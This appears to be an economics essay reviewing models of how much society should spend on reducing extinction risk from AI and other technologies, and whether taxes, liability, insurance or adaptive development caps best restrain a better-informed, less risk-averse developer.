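A society can also spend money to make the technology safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the same $10 million value of a life, which implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year.

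That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Removing only a fifth of it would be worth about 1 percent of GDP a year. In most of the cases that Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Klement reports in *preventing the terminator scenario* that some of the results are much higher. The best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is half that assumed in the main case, and 5.9 percent if spending can cut the risk by only 20 percent instead of half.

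Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison suggests that in practice governments pay far less than $10 million a life. At the Covid rate, a 1 percent risk spread over 20 years would justify giving up about 0.7 percent of GDP a year. That rate is probably too low for a danger that would kill everyone, because Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose.

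*The Economics of p(doom)* gives far larger amounts. Even with log utility, society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because, in an economy growing at 30 percent a year, people who give up that much are about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. However, the first few years would be miserable, and the figure depends on the boom happening.

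### Why a greater danger might weaken the response

People may spend too little on prevention even after they accept that the danger is real. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, because they are less likely to live to enjoy what they save for.

The risk of their own death does less to discourage people from saving if they care about their children, since the children can enjoy the savings instead. If each generation replaces itself and people value their descendants' consumption as much as their own, individual deaths don't affect how much a family values the future. Extinction would kill the descendants too, so the risk of it makes future benefits worth less. With an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95 percent of its value. If people come to believe that the risk is 2 percent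 a year, it keeps only 36 percent, and they would invest less in anything that takes a long time to produce benefits, including some kinds of safety research.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk, because they then expect a longer future and become more patient again. Cutting a constant risk from 2 percent a year to 1 percent raises humanity's expected survival from 50 years to 100. Cutting the risk from 11 percent to 10 adds less than a year, so the paradox is most troublesome when a measure deals with one danger and leaves larger ones in place. The paradox also comes from a model of rational people, with no evidence that anyone who learns about extinction risk actually saves less.

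### When faster growth lowers the risk

Jones's simple model assumes that society faces no further danger of extinction once it stops using the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting technological progress is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year, a society that never advanced would have a 63 percent chance of destroying itself within 1,000 years. They count as self-destruction any catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces human welfare to about zero.

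Growth can shorten the dangerous period by bringing forward inventions that reduce the danger and by making people willing to pay more for safety. People will pay more because a year of life becomes more valuable as consumption rises. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13. Each year of consumption is also twice as large, so the value in dollars more than quadruples. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this greater willingness to pay a "pivot to safety" and considers it consistent with the data.

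The yearly risk of extinction may rise as a society develops and fall once it is rich enough, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If the dangerous period would last 200 years at today's pace of development, with a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the total risk would be 33 percent. Developing twice as fast would halve the time spent at each stage and reduce the total risk to 18 percent.

This works only if the danger depends on how long society spends at each stage. Gan separates that kind of risk from the risk of advancing to the next stage, such as the danger of an untried experiment. Doing the same experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), write that faster growth makes this second kind of risk worse if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. That might happen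 if hurrying left less time to check each result.

Suppose that at today's pace existing technologies contribute 0.02 to the cumulative hazard and new experiments contribute 0.18. Suppose also that doubling the pace of experiments quadruples their hazard per year, and so doubles their total contribution. Overall risk is then lowest at a third of today's pace, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 0.20 to 0.12. The paper finds that the safest rate of growth is always above zero when existing technologies are dangerous, and that it may easily be high. It could still be well below the current rate, as in this example. 2PM goes further than the paper when it concludes from it that slowing technological progress usually raises the risk.

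Society must also buy the safety it can afford. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who decides for everyone how much to spend on safety, whereas competing firms may spend too little. In their formula, as *The Economics of p(doom)* presents it, humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output spent on safety approaches 100 percent quickly enough.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version of the model because it tied the risk to consumption. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's argument, the worst risks more plausibly come from technology, so the model gives little reason to expect them to fall. The later version partly answers this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly, but it still relies on society being able to reduce the risk by spending money.

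A regulator could slow the most dangerous AI or pathogen research without slowing vaccines, better ventilation or general prosperity. But if AI were the main source of growth, as Jones assumes, slowing it would also delay the wealth that pays for safety.

### How much innovation a rule might prevent

The best evidence that legal risk can deter innovation comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a surge in the legal risk facing US companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply relative to comparable technologies, but the suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly, so the damage fell on the suppliers' customers. A supplier that earns little from implant makers has good reason to stop selling to them if a lawsuit could cost it far more.

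Other results are milder. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that medical device firms introduced fewer new products in categories where lawsuits had occurred, but not in other categories, and that the firms did not patent less. Liability can also encourage some inventions. MD+DI's *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* reports that when US states limited malpractice claims, doctors had less reason to adopt low-risk devices as a defence against lawsuits. Companies then became less likely to develop lower-value technologies, but development of the most valuable ones was unaffected.

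Regulators of AI or pathogen research should expect similar side effects. A company that makes DNA to order might turn away vaccine researchers if it feared liability for an outbreak. But the size of the effect in implants is a poor guide to its size in these technologies. A faulty implant injures one patient at a time, and there is no benefit when fear of lawsuits keeps good implants off the market. When a technology might kill everyone, the regulator wants to prevent some of the work that a rule stops.

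Jones's second model gives a rough idea of how much lost innovation would be tolerable. Suppose a rule permanently cut AI-driven growth from 10 percent a year to 6 percent without affecting death rates. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the rule would be worth having if it removed a one-time extinction risk of 1.2 percent. With log utility, it would have to remove a risk of 18 percent.

### How much future generations count

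In Jones's simple model, caring more about future generations does not make a regulator more cautious. Future people would share both the higher consumption and the risk of never existing, so their number appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out.

In other models, the effect of a lower discount rate depends on risk aversion. With log utility and 30 percent growth, *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34 to 88 percent, because a more patient society places more value on centuries of rapid growth. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because growth soon stops adding much to well-being and a more patient society still cares more about losing a long future.

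The discount rate also depends on whether society cares about total or average well-being. If it cares about the total, a future with more people counts for more, so population growth offsets some of the discounting. Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view would justify more caution.

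Giving more weight to future generations can increase the extinction risk that is acceptable. Jones considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption and halves the death rate, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. Lowering the discount rate to almost zero raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer and the population would grow faster forever. If the AI did not lengthen lives, the same change in the discount rate would lower the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. The 91 percent figure depends partly on endless population growth. In a simpler example where the number of births stays constant, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and Jones finds that someone who weights all generations equally should accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

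The 91 percent figure applies to a regulator who must adopt the AI now or never have it, so it is not a reason to hurry. If the same AI would still be available a year later, waiting that year would be worthwhile even if it reduced extinction risk by only about half a percentage point.

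## Why taxes and liability may not stop a developer in time

The calculations so far assume that society can directly choose how far to develop a technology. In practice, companies and laboratories choose, and a government can only influence them. Economists often prefer rules that leave the decision with the company but change what it pays. A developer pays a tax as it develops the technology, whereas legal liability makes it pay for harm afterwards. Both can work well for ordinary risks, but they can fail when a developer knows more than the regulator and has less to lose than everyone else.

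### A developer that knows more than its regulator

Koh and Sanguanmoo built their model to find out which rules still work in that situation. In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator at first agree on the odds. The developer can raise the technology's level over time but never lower it, and at every level decides whether to stop or go on.

The developer and the regulator both learn as the level rises, but the developer always knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator doesn't know how the developer will learn, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each rule by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest average payoff to society across every way the developer might learn. Tax revenue doesn't count as a gain or a loss, because the government can hand it back.

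The developer is also less risk-averse than society. Its payoff is g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is an increasing function that curves upwards, so gains count for more relative to losses. A race between firms can have this effect even if no firm is naturally reckless. In one version of the model, rival firms share what they learn, a disaster would hit them all, and each profits only from its own work. Every firm then develops the technology as far as the firm with the most to gain does.

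Suppose, for example, that a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, each extra level is worth 1 unit to society. If it is dangerous, each extra level does harm equal to the level already reached, so going from level 10 to 11 does about 10 units of harm. Society should stop when the expected harm from going further equals the expected gain, which happens when the level equals the odds that the technology is safe. Here the odds are 4 to 1, so society should stop at level 4. If the developer gets the full gain but bears only half the harm, it will go to level 8.

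### How a little learning makes things worse

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the developer learns as it goes, the worst pattern of learning for society is weak optimism. Under this pattern, the developer either finds conclusive evidence that the technology is harmful and stops, or finds nothing and becomes slightly more confident, just enough to justify the next level by its own standards but not by society's.

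If m is the initial chance that the technology is safe, and F is the chance that bad news has arrived by now, a developer that has heard no bad news has confidence m/(1 − F) that the technology is safe. In the example, m is 0.8 and the developer needs 90 percent confidence to go as far as level 18, which requires F = 0.11. Bad news arrives only if the technology is dangerous, which has a 20 percent chance, so by level 18 it has exposed 56 percent of dangerous technologies. The other 44 percent reach level 18 undetected. With the same 90 percent confidence, society would have stopped at level 9.

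The developer is reasoning correctly, and it has better grounds for confidence than when it started. Beyond level 8, each level brings an expected gain of 0.8, because the developer never abandons a safe technology. The expected harm is 1.6 a level. It stays constant because bad news leads the developer to abandon dangerous technologies at the same rate as the harm from each remaining one grows. The developer bears half of this harm, so it breaks even by continuing, while society loses 0.8 on every level.

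A little learning can be much worse than none, even though complete knowledge would be far better than either. If the technology can go as far as level 100, society's expected payoff is about −74 when the developer learns a little, 0 when it learns nothing and stops at level 8, and 80 when it learns the truth at the start.

Companies often argue that they can be trusted because they learn as they go. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Gradual release may well be good engineering, but whether it protects the public depends on how much danger it reveals and how sure the company wants to be before continuing.

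In this model, a developer with modest expectations of what it will learn is no safer. Under weak optimism, the next level is already worth taking on current beliefs, so the developer doesn't need the hope of learning something useful, which might otherwise lead it to take a step that looks unprofitable. A developer that looks only one step ahead would also continue.

### A tax that starts out right

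The usual remedy for a company that ignores part of the harm it causes is a tax equal to that part. In the example, a tax of 0.4 per level would equal the ignored harm at the start. With this tax, the developer stops at level 4 at 80 percent confidence, as society would want. The table shows the level the developer would choose at higher confidence if it expected to learn nothing more.

| Confidence that the technology is safe | Best level for society | Developer's choice without a tax | Developer's choice with a tax of 0.4 a level |
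|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| 95% | 19 | 38 | 22 |
| 98% | 49 | 98 | 58 |

The tax is set correctly for today's beliefs, but it becomes too low once the developer grows more confident. The developer then goes further than society would with the same information. If its confidence rises just fast enough to keep it going despite the tax, society's expected payoff at level 100 is about −11. That is far better than the −74 expected without the tax, but worse than the 1.6 expected from stopping at level 4.

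A regulator that saw everything the developer saw could keep adjusting the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo derive their worst case for a regulator that learns nothing on its own. They think this fairly describes the short run, or a regulator that lags far behind.

Taxes can work under narrower conditions. If the developer did all its learning before it started, a tax that rose with the level could be correct for every possible belief. In the example, that tax would be 0.4 at level 4 and 0.45 at level 9, and would approach 0.5 at higher levels. Earlier economists found that a regulator could also design a suitable tax for a developer that learns along the way, if the regulator knew the pattern of learning in advance and only the developer's current confidence mattered. Without that knowledge, a developer that hopes further tests will settle the question might instead give up too soon, because the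 rising tax takes a larger cut of later gains.

The regulator must also know how much of the harm the developer bears. Suppose it sets the tax at 0.4 because it thinks the developer bears half, when the true share is a quarter. The developer then goes straight to level 8, twice as far as society would want, before learning anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no tax can cap society's losses if the regulator is unsure about both the developer's preferences and learning, and the harm from a dangerous technology outgrows the benefit from a safe one. They propose a hard limit instead.

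### How small a difference matters

The severity of the worst case depends on how much less risk-averse the developer is than society. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's numerical example, consumption at level l is e^(al) if the technology is safe and e^(−bl) if it is harmful. They set a and b to 1 and give the regulator a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, so society's payoff is −1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Today's consumption is therefore worth −1, and unlimited consumption is worth 0.

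If the developer's coefficient is 1.6, society's worst-case payoff levels off as the highest possible level of development rises. If the coefficient is 1.4, the payoff falls without bound. For a technology with an even chance of being safe, the payoff with a coefficient of 1.6 levels off near −3, which is as bad as living for certain on a third of today's consumption. If development of that technology can go as far as level 20, the worst case is about −3 with a coefficient of 1.6 and about −134 with a coefficient of 1.4.

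Such a small difference matters so much because raising the level has two opposing effects on expected harm. Bad news removes dangerous technologies, but those that remain become more harmful. With a coefficient of 1.6, each level leaves 30 percent as many undetected dangerous technologies as the level before, while the harm from going further is 2.7 times as great. Expected harm, the product of the two, therefore shrinks by 18 percent a level. With a coefficient of 1.4, each level leaves 45 percent as many, so expected harm grows by 22 percent a level.

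In general, the payoff falls without bound when:

(γP − 1)/(γA − 1) > 1 + a/b

Here γP is the regulator's coefficient and γA is the developer's. If a equals b and γP is 2, the dividing line for γA is 1.5. If consumption would fall ten times as fast in the harmful case as it would rise in the safe one, the dividing line rises to about 1.91, so even a developer almost as cautious as society could cause unlimited losses.

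"Unlimited" is not literally true here, because extinction sets a lower limit, as it does with the dismal theorem. At level 20, a harmful technology would cut consumption to less than a hundred-millionth of today's, and people would have died long before that. If being dead counts as −7 on this scale, as in Jones's figures for a coefficient of 2, society's average payoff could not fall below −3.5. But that figure still represents a 50 percent chance of extinction.

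### Do real developers behave like this?

Koh and Sanguanmoo think weak optimism arises naturally when harm is rare and extreme, as with a pandemic from an altered virus or a catastrophe caused by AI. Confidence grows as long as nothing goes wrong. They point out that many AI scientists at the frontier worry about dangerous systems but keep developing them, which they consider consistent with weak optimism.

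A scientist's decision to carry on despite the danger is consistent with the worst case, but it is weak evidence for it. The scientist might carry on because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, or because the benefits seem worth a large risk. Either motive would make someone less risk-averse in the model's sense, but neither shows that their confidence is rising, let alone at the rate the worst case requires. Testing the idea would require tracking what developers believe about the danger over several years and comparing it with the confidence they say they need.

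No real series of test results would keep a developer exactly on the borderline between stopping and continuing, but society can also lose under much less exact patterns. In the example without a tax, the developer is willing to go beyond level 18 if tests have exposed at least 56 percent of dangerous technologies, while society gains from going further only if tests have exposed at least 78 percent. Between those two figures, the developer is willing to continue even though society does not gain from it.

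The model fits less well if the first bad news is the extinction itself. In the model, bad news arrives in time for the developer to stop, so society suffers only the harm done up to that level. An extinction would leave no one to stop development. Survivors can still become more confident that the technology is safe, but for survival alone to raise their confidence from 80 to 90 percent, a dangerous technology must have had a 56 percent chance of killing everyone by then. Overall, people would have run an 11 percent risk of extinction, and the information they gained could not have prevented it.

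If the hazard rate is low, however, survival is only weak evidence of safety, and a developer that reasons correctly should hardly become more confident. A developer whose confidence rises quickly must therefore be relying on something else, such as laboratory tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote computer scientists who expect safety tests of sufficiently capable AI agents to be "either dangerous or uninformative". If those scientists are right, the greater danger may be that developers were too confident to begin with.

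### Making the developer pay for harm

Liability avoids the main weakness of a tax. Suppose the courts in the example made the developer pay for the half of the harm that it would otherwise ignore. The developer would then face the same gains and losses as society, so it would stop at the point that is best for society, whatever it had learned privately. Neither the regulator nor the court would need to know the odds in advance.

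In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives liability the leading role in governing AI. He argues that tort law, under which people sue for injuries, directly addresses the central policy problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on people who have no say in what the companies do.

Under existing US law, victims of an AI system would usually have to prove that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. They would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts don't accept "not building the system" as one. Identifying one is hard when even the company's engineers don't know why the system did what it did. Weil would instead make the company pay even if it was careful, a rule called strict liability. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, courts already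 apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. Courts could also treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, or a state legislature could require them to.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence because it gives more weight to benefits that the developer doesn't receive. Suppose an AI system does $3 billion of good, of which the developer receives $1 billion, and $2 billion of harm. Strict liability would lead the developer to abandon the system, even though society would gain $1 billion overall. Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove. If a system did something that would be a crime or a deliberate injury if a human did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company had been careless.

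This objection is reasonable when the harm is limited, but it applies to every rule that charges for harm, including a tax. The objection also matters less as the possible harm grows. For the largest harms, a developer under strict liability would pay too little.

### Bankruptcy and extinction

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only $100 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the company. Weil writes in Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the accident might be.

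A reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the full proposal, suggested dividing liability among the company, its programmers and whoever operated the system. Weil replied that this would raise the amount victims could recover by less than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold increase would cover only a tenth of the harm in the example.

Nobody can sue after human extinction, so a company that cared only about money would ignore the risk of causing it. Its managers presumably don't want to die, which gives them some reason to be careful, but liability adds nothing to that reason. Weil accepts in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

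Koh and Sanguanmoo add a problem specific to new technologies. A court can make a developer pay for a danger only after development has gone far enough to reveal it, but regulation was meant to stop development before that point.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. Courts normally add these payments to compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also impose them when an AI system causes a smaller harm related to a much larger, uninsurable risk, so that the company pays for the catastrophe that might have happened.

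Suppose the same company also has a 1 percent chance each year of a small accident that kills ten people. The catastrophe's expected harm is $1 billion a year. To charge the company for that harm only through damages for small accidents, a court would have to add $100 billion ($1 billion divided by 0.01) to the damages for each one. The added amount would fall to $10 billion if small accidents happened ten times as often, and rise to $1 trillion, which the company couldn't pay, if they happened a tenth as often.

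So the method depends on frequent near misses, and it is also limited by how much a company can pay before going bankrupt. If the harm is extinction, which Posner values at a minimum of $600 trillion, the same 1-in-10,000 chance would require the company to pay $600 billion for each small accident, even if such accidents had a 10 percent chance of happening each year. In replies to readers, Weil concedes that the framework would not work very well if warning shots are rare, or if the people in charge expect them to be. He adds that it isn't clear whether any politically viable policy would do much about such risks.

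Companies might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A laboratory could stop minor infections among its staff by buying better gloves, while doing nothing about a ventilation fault that might release an engineered virus. Weil recognises this problem and would base punitive damages on how much the precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. A court would then have to judge how far buying better gloves reduces the chance of a pandemic, which is much harder than deciding who caused an injury.

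US law is also far from allowing this. Courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and base damages on harm that never occurred, for which Weil knows of no precedent. He considers legislation more likely. With a statute, companies could also know beforehand what they would have to pay. Courts can't announce in advance how they will decide, so if AI advances very quickly, the first cases may still be in progress when the dangerous systems arrive.

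### Compulsory insurance

Legislation could also require developers to buy insurance. Weil would require more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before release. A company that couldn't find an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy could not legally proceed. The requirement is meant to give the decision to a more cautious party, the insurer, in case the company's managers underrate the risk or expect no near misses. A notice for a Harvard talk in February 2026 shows that Weil still proposes insurance together with strict liability and punitive damages.

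Compulsory insurance works better when it also covers punitive damages. If the company in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover for the catastrophe alone, the insurer's expected payout would be only $10 million a year, the same 1 percent of the expected harm as before. If the policy also had to cover punitive damages of $100 billion for a small accident with a 1 percent annual chance, the expected payout would rise by $1 billion a year. The company would then pay roughly the right price for the risk every year, whether or not anything went wrong. This works only if insurers can pay $100 billion when a claim arrives.

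Insurers must also know what to charge. They usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can even list all the events that might happen, let alone estimate their probabilities. An AI company may face harms that no one has yet imagined, whereas a drug company knows that a new medicine might damage the liver and what that damage looks like.

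Terrorism insurance offers a partial model. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and gave them the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, regularly and on a larger scale. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and separate underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Separating the groups should make underwriters less likely to believe an account because they helped write it.

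This would probably be better than pricing from past claims alone, and it might reveal precautions that nobody had considered. But a detailed story about Atlanta helps an insurer estimate the cost of a bomb far more than the chance of one. Underwriters would still have to use their judgement to estimate the probabilities, which experts already disagree about widely. A developer could also look for the most optimistic insurer, since it needs to persuade only one. And no insurer pays out after an extinction, so insurers would have no more financial reason than the developer to worry about it, apart from the punitive damages they might have to cover for near misses.

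### Fear of finding out

Liability may also discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests its system and finds something alarming creates evidence that a victim's lawyer can use. Ramakrishnan expects this to make AI companies less willing to investigate new risks and disclose them, and thinks no change in the liability rules could adequately fix it. Strict liability might reduce the problem, since victims would not have to prove that the company knew of the danger or should have known. Punitive damages could bring the problem back, because a company's own research might be the best evidence that a small accident was related to a much larger risk.

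The effect would be especially harmful under weak optimism. In the example, 44 percent of dangerous technologies get through because the developer's tests detect only some of them. A developer that avoids the most revealing tests will miss more. Unless it recognises how little its remaining tests could have revealed, it will treat finding no danger as a reason to continue. The public relies heavily on developers to discover these risks, since few others have access to the systems. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks.

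## Limits that rise or fall with the evidence

A regulator can cap development instead of charging for it. Economists have compared the two approaches since Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity.

### Fixing a price or fixing an amount

A regulator who knew every cost and benefit could get the same result by ordering companies to clean up 50 tons of pollution or by setting the payment per ton at which they would choose to clean up 50 tons. If costs turn out higher or lower than the regulator expected, the payment will lead companies to clean up a different amount, while the order will still get 50 tons cleaned up but at a different cost for the last ton.

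Suppose each ton costs $1 more to clean up than the one before, and the cost of every ton might turn out $10 higher or lower than expected. With a fixed price per ton, companies would clean up 10 tons fewer if costs were high and 10 tons more if costs were low. This would save $50 on average compared with fixing the amount of cleanup, because companies would do more of the work when it is cheaper. But it would sometimes leave the air too dirty. If the benefit of another ton falls by $4 with each ton cleaned up, varying the amount reduces benefits by $200 on average, so fixing the amount is better by $150. If the benefit falls by only 50 cents with each ton, the loss is $25, so fixing the price is better by $25.

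Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price is:

σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost (100 in the example), C″ is how fast marginal cost rises (1), and B″ is how fast marginal benefit changes, which is negative (−4 or −0.5). The regulator should fix a price if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and an amount if marginal benefit is steeper. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that the same rule holds for each of several governments whose pollution affects the others, provided their uncertainties are independent.

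An emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights is an example of a steep benefit, because too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless. Offering a price for each flight would attract the cheapest operators but might attract the wrong number of them, so it would be safer to order the right number of flights. Weitzman thought that planners would often prefer to fix amounts because a price can go disastrously wrong in more situations than an amount can.

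The formula does not clearly favor either a fixed limit or a charge for a technology that might cause extinction. If a virus would start spreading between people after a few more mutations, the benefit of further restraint changes sharply near that point, and the regulator should fix an amount. If each month of work adds about the same danger, the benefit of further restraint stays roughly constant, and a charge would work better. Nobody knows which description fits AI. A charge also has an advantage when there are many independent producers, because those that can cut back cheaply will cut back most. This advantage matters more for the many laboratories that handle pathogens than for the few companies building the most advanced AI.

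### Planning for the worst case

Weitzman's regulator knows the two slopes and how uncertain the costs are, but can choose only a single price or a single amount. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) lets the regulator charge any price for any amount, including a rate that changes with use, but gives it less information. The regulator knows how much people want to use a product and the average harm per unit, but not which users do the most harm, and it judges each policy by its worst case.

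Suppose 100 laboratories buy DNA made to order. One buys 50 units a year and the others buy one each. The harm per unit, averaged across laboratories, is $10. If all the laboratories are equally dangerous, the total harm is $1,490. If all the danger comes from the largest buyer, each of its units does $1,000 of harm and the total is $50,000. A tax of $10 a unit might lead that laboratory to buy 45 units instead of 50, but the worst case would still be $45,000. A ceiling of 5 units would reduce the worst case to $5,000.

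Kang proves that this regulator should set a ceiling on use and not tax any use below it. The worst-case harm depends only on the heaviest users, so taxing everyone else would discourage useful work without reducing that harm.

A uniform tax is still optimal if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit. The worst case is then that all users do the same harm per unit, and the best policy is a tax equal to the average harm, which is $10 here. The largest buyers of DNA might do less harm per unit if they are established vaccine companies with good safety procedures. The same pattern is less plausible for AI, because the companies that use the most computing power also tend to build the most capable systems.

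The case for a ceiling also depends on how much harm a single user might do. Kang studies activities that help other people, where the equivalent of a ceiling is a minimum. If nobody's activity can help others very much, a subsidy with two rates is better than a minimum, but the minimum becomes optimal again once the possible benefit per unit is large enough. By the same reasoning, a hard ceiling should suit a technology that might cause extinction.

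### How the regulator finds the limit

Kang's regulator sets its policy once, but a regulator of a new technology can change its mind as evidence arrives, so Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive limit. The developer may do as it likes below the limit, with no tax or subsidy, but may not go beyond it. The regulator sets the limit by working out where it would stop if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. It does not need to know what the developer has learned or how much risk the developer would accept.

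The technology in the earlier example has an 80 percent chance of being safe, so the odds of safety are 4 to 1. The best level for society equals those odds, which is level 4, but the developer would go to level 8. If the regulator expects to learn nothing more, it sets the cap at level 4, where the expected payoff is 1.6.

Now suppose the regulator can run a test when development reaches level 2. A safe technology passes two times in three, and a dangerous one passes one time in three. A pass therefore doubles the odds that the technology is safe, from 4:1 to 8:1, and a failure halves them to 2:1. The regulator raises the cap to 8 after a pass and lowers it to 2 after a failure. The expected payoff rises from 1.6 to 2.4, even though the test is wrong one time in three.

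The regulator must also consider what it might learn by allowing a little more development. Without a test, it would cap development at level 4. If it could run the test at level 5 but no earlier, it should let the developer reach level 5, for an expected payoff of 1.8. If the test had to wait until level 6, the expected payoff of allowing development that far would be only 1.3, so the regulator should keep the cap at 4.

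### Why no other rule can guarantee more

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove (Theorem 1) that no rule has a higher worst-case guarantee than this limit, whether or not the regulator knows the developer's preferences.

They first show that no rule can guarantee more than direct control. The developer might learn exactly what the regulator learns. Whatever taxes, subsidies or caps this developer faces, it bases its decision to stop on information the regulator also has, so a regulator in direct control could have stopped at the same points. The best plan for direct control therefore does at least as well as any rule in this case. In the example without a test, no rule can guarantee more than 1.6.

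The adaptive limit always achieves at least that much. If the developer reaches the cap, society gets the same result as under direct control. If the developer stops earlier, society does at least as well as if the developer had continued to the cap, because society would also want to stop if it knew what the developer knows.

This is because the developer is less cautious than society. Going further makes the outcome better if the technology is safe and worse if it is dangerous, and the developer gives more weight to the gain than society does. So if the developer's information implies that society would benefit from continuing, the developer would benefit too. A developer that stops before reaching the cap must therefore have found something that would make society stop. In the example, a developer that stops at level 3 must think the odds of safety are no better than 1.5 to 1, and at those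 odds society would have stopped at level 1.5. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds for any pattern of learning, including when the developer could discover more by continuing.

A tax below the cap would invalidate this argument. With a tax of 0.7 a level, a developer that was still 80 percent confident would stop at level 1, so the regulator could not infer from the stop that the developer had found any danger.

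Under the adaptive limit, society can only benefit if the developer knows more. If the developer discovered at level 1 whether the technology was safe, it would abandon a dangerous one immediately and take a safe one to level 4, and the expected payoff would rise from 1.6 to 3.1. Weak optimism does a lot of damage without a cap, but it does none here because the developer has to stop at level 4.

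The guarantee also holds if the developer chooses how much to investigate and the regulator doesn't know how costly investigation is. This matters if fear of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to look for danger. The regulator can't raise the guarantee by asking developers what they know and offering better terms for good news, because in the worst case they know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Forcing them to hand over test results could raise it, because that gives the regulator more evidence of its own.

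### Why subsidies make the limit worse

Other rules can match the adaptive limit's guarantee, which is the highest possible. Any such rule must have a hard cap in the same place and let the developer reach it without paying more than it would have paid for stopping earlier. The government could therefore pay the developer to continue to the cap without lowering the guarantee, since in the worst case the developer learns nothing and reaches the cap anyway.

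When the developer does learn something, the subsidy makes it less responsive to bad news. Suppose that at level 1 it finds evidence that lowers its confidence from 80 to 25 percent, and it expects to learn nothing more. Without the subsidy, it would stop at once, as society would want. But with a subsidy of 0.5 a level, it would continue to level 2, and society would lose about 0.9 on average.

According to Theorem 2, the adaptive limit does at least as well as any other rule with the same guarantee, whatever the developer learns or wants, and in some cases it does better. The comparison leaves out only rules that switch back and forth between penalising and rewarding further development. Any of those rules that does better than the adaptive limit in some cases does worse in others. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that subsidies may help explain why some regulatory sandboxes for financial products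 have worked badly.

### Whether the regulator will keep the limit

A regulator might later want to change a rule it has announced, and developers will plan for that. For example, a company that stopped at level 2 might ask for a subsidy to continue. Under the adaptive limit, the regulator has good reason to refuse, because a developer that won't continue without a subsidy must have learned something that would make society stop too.

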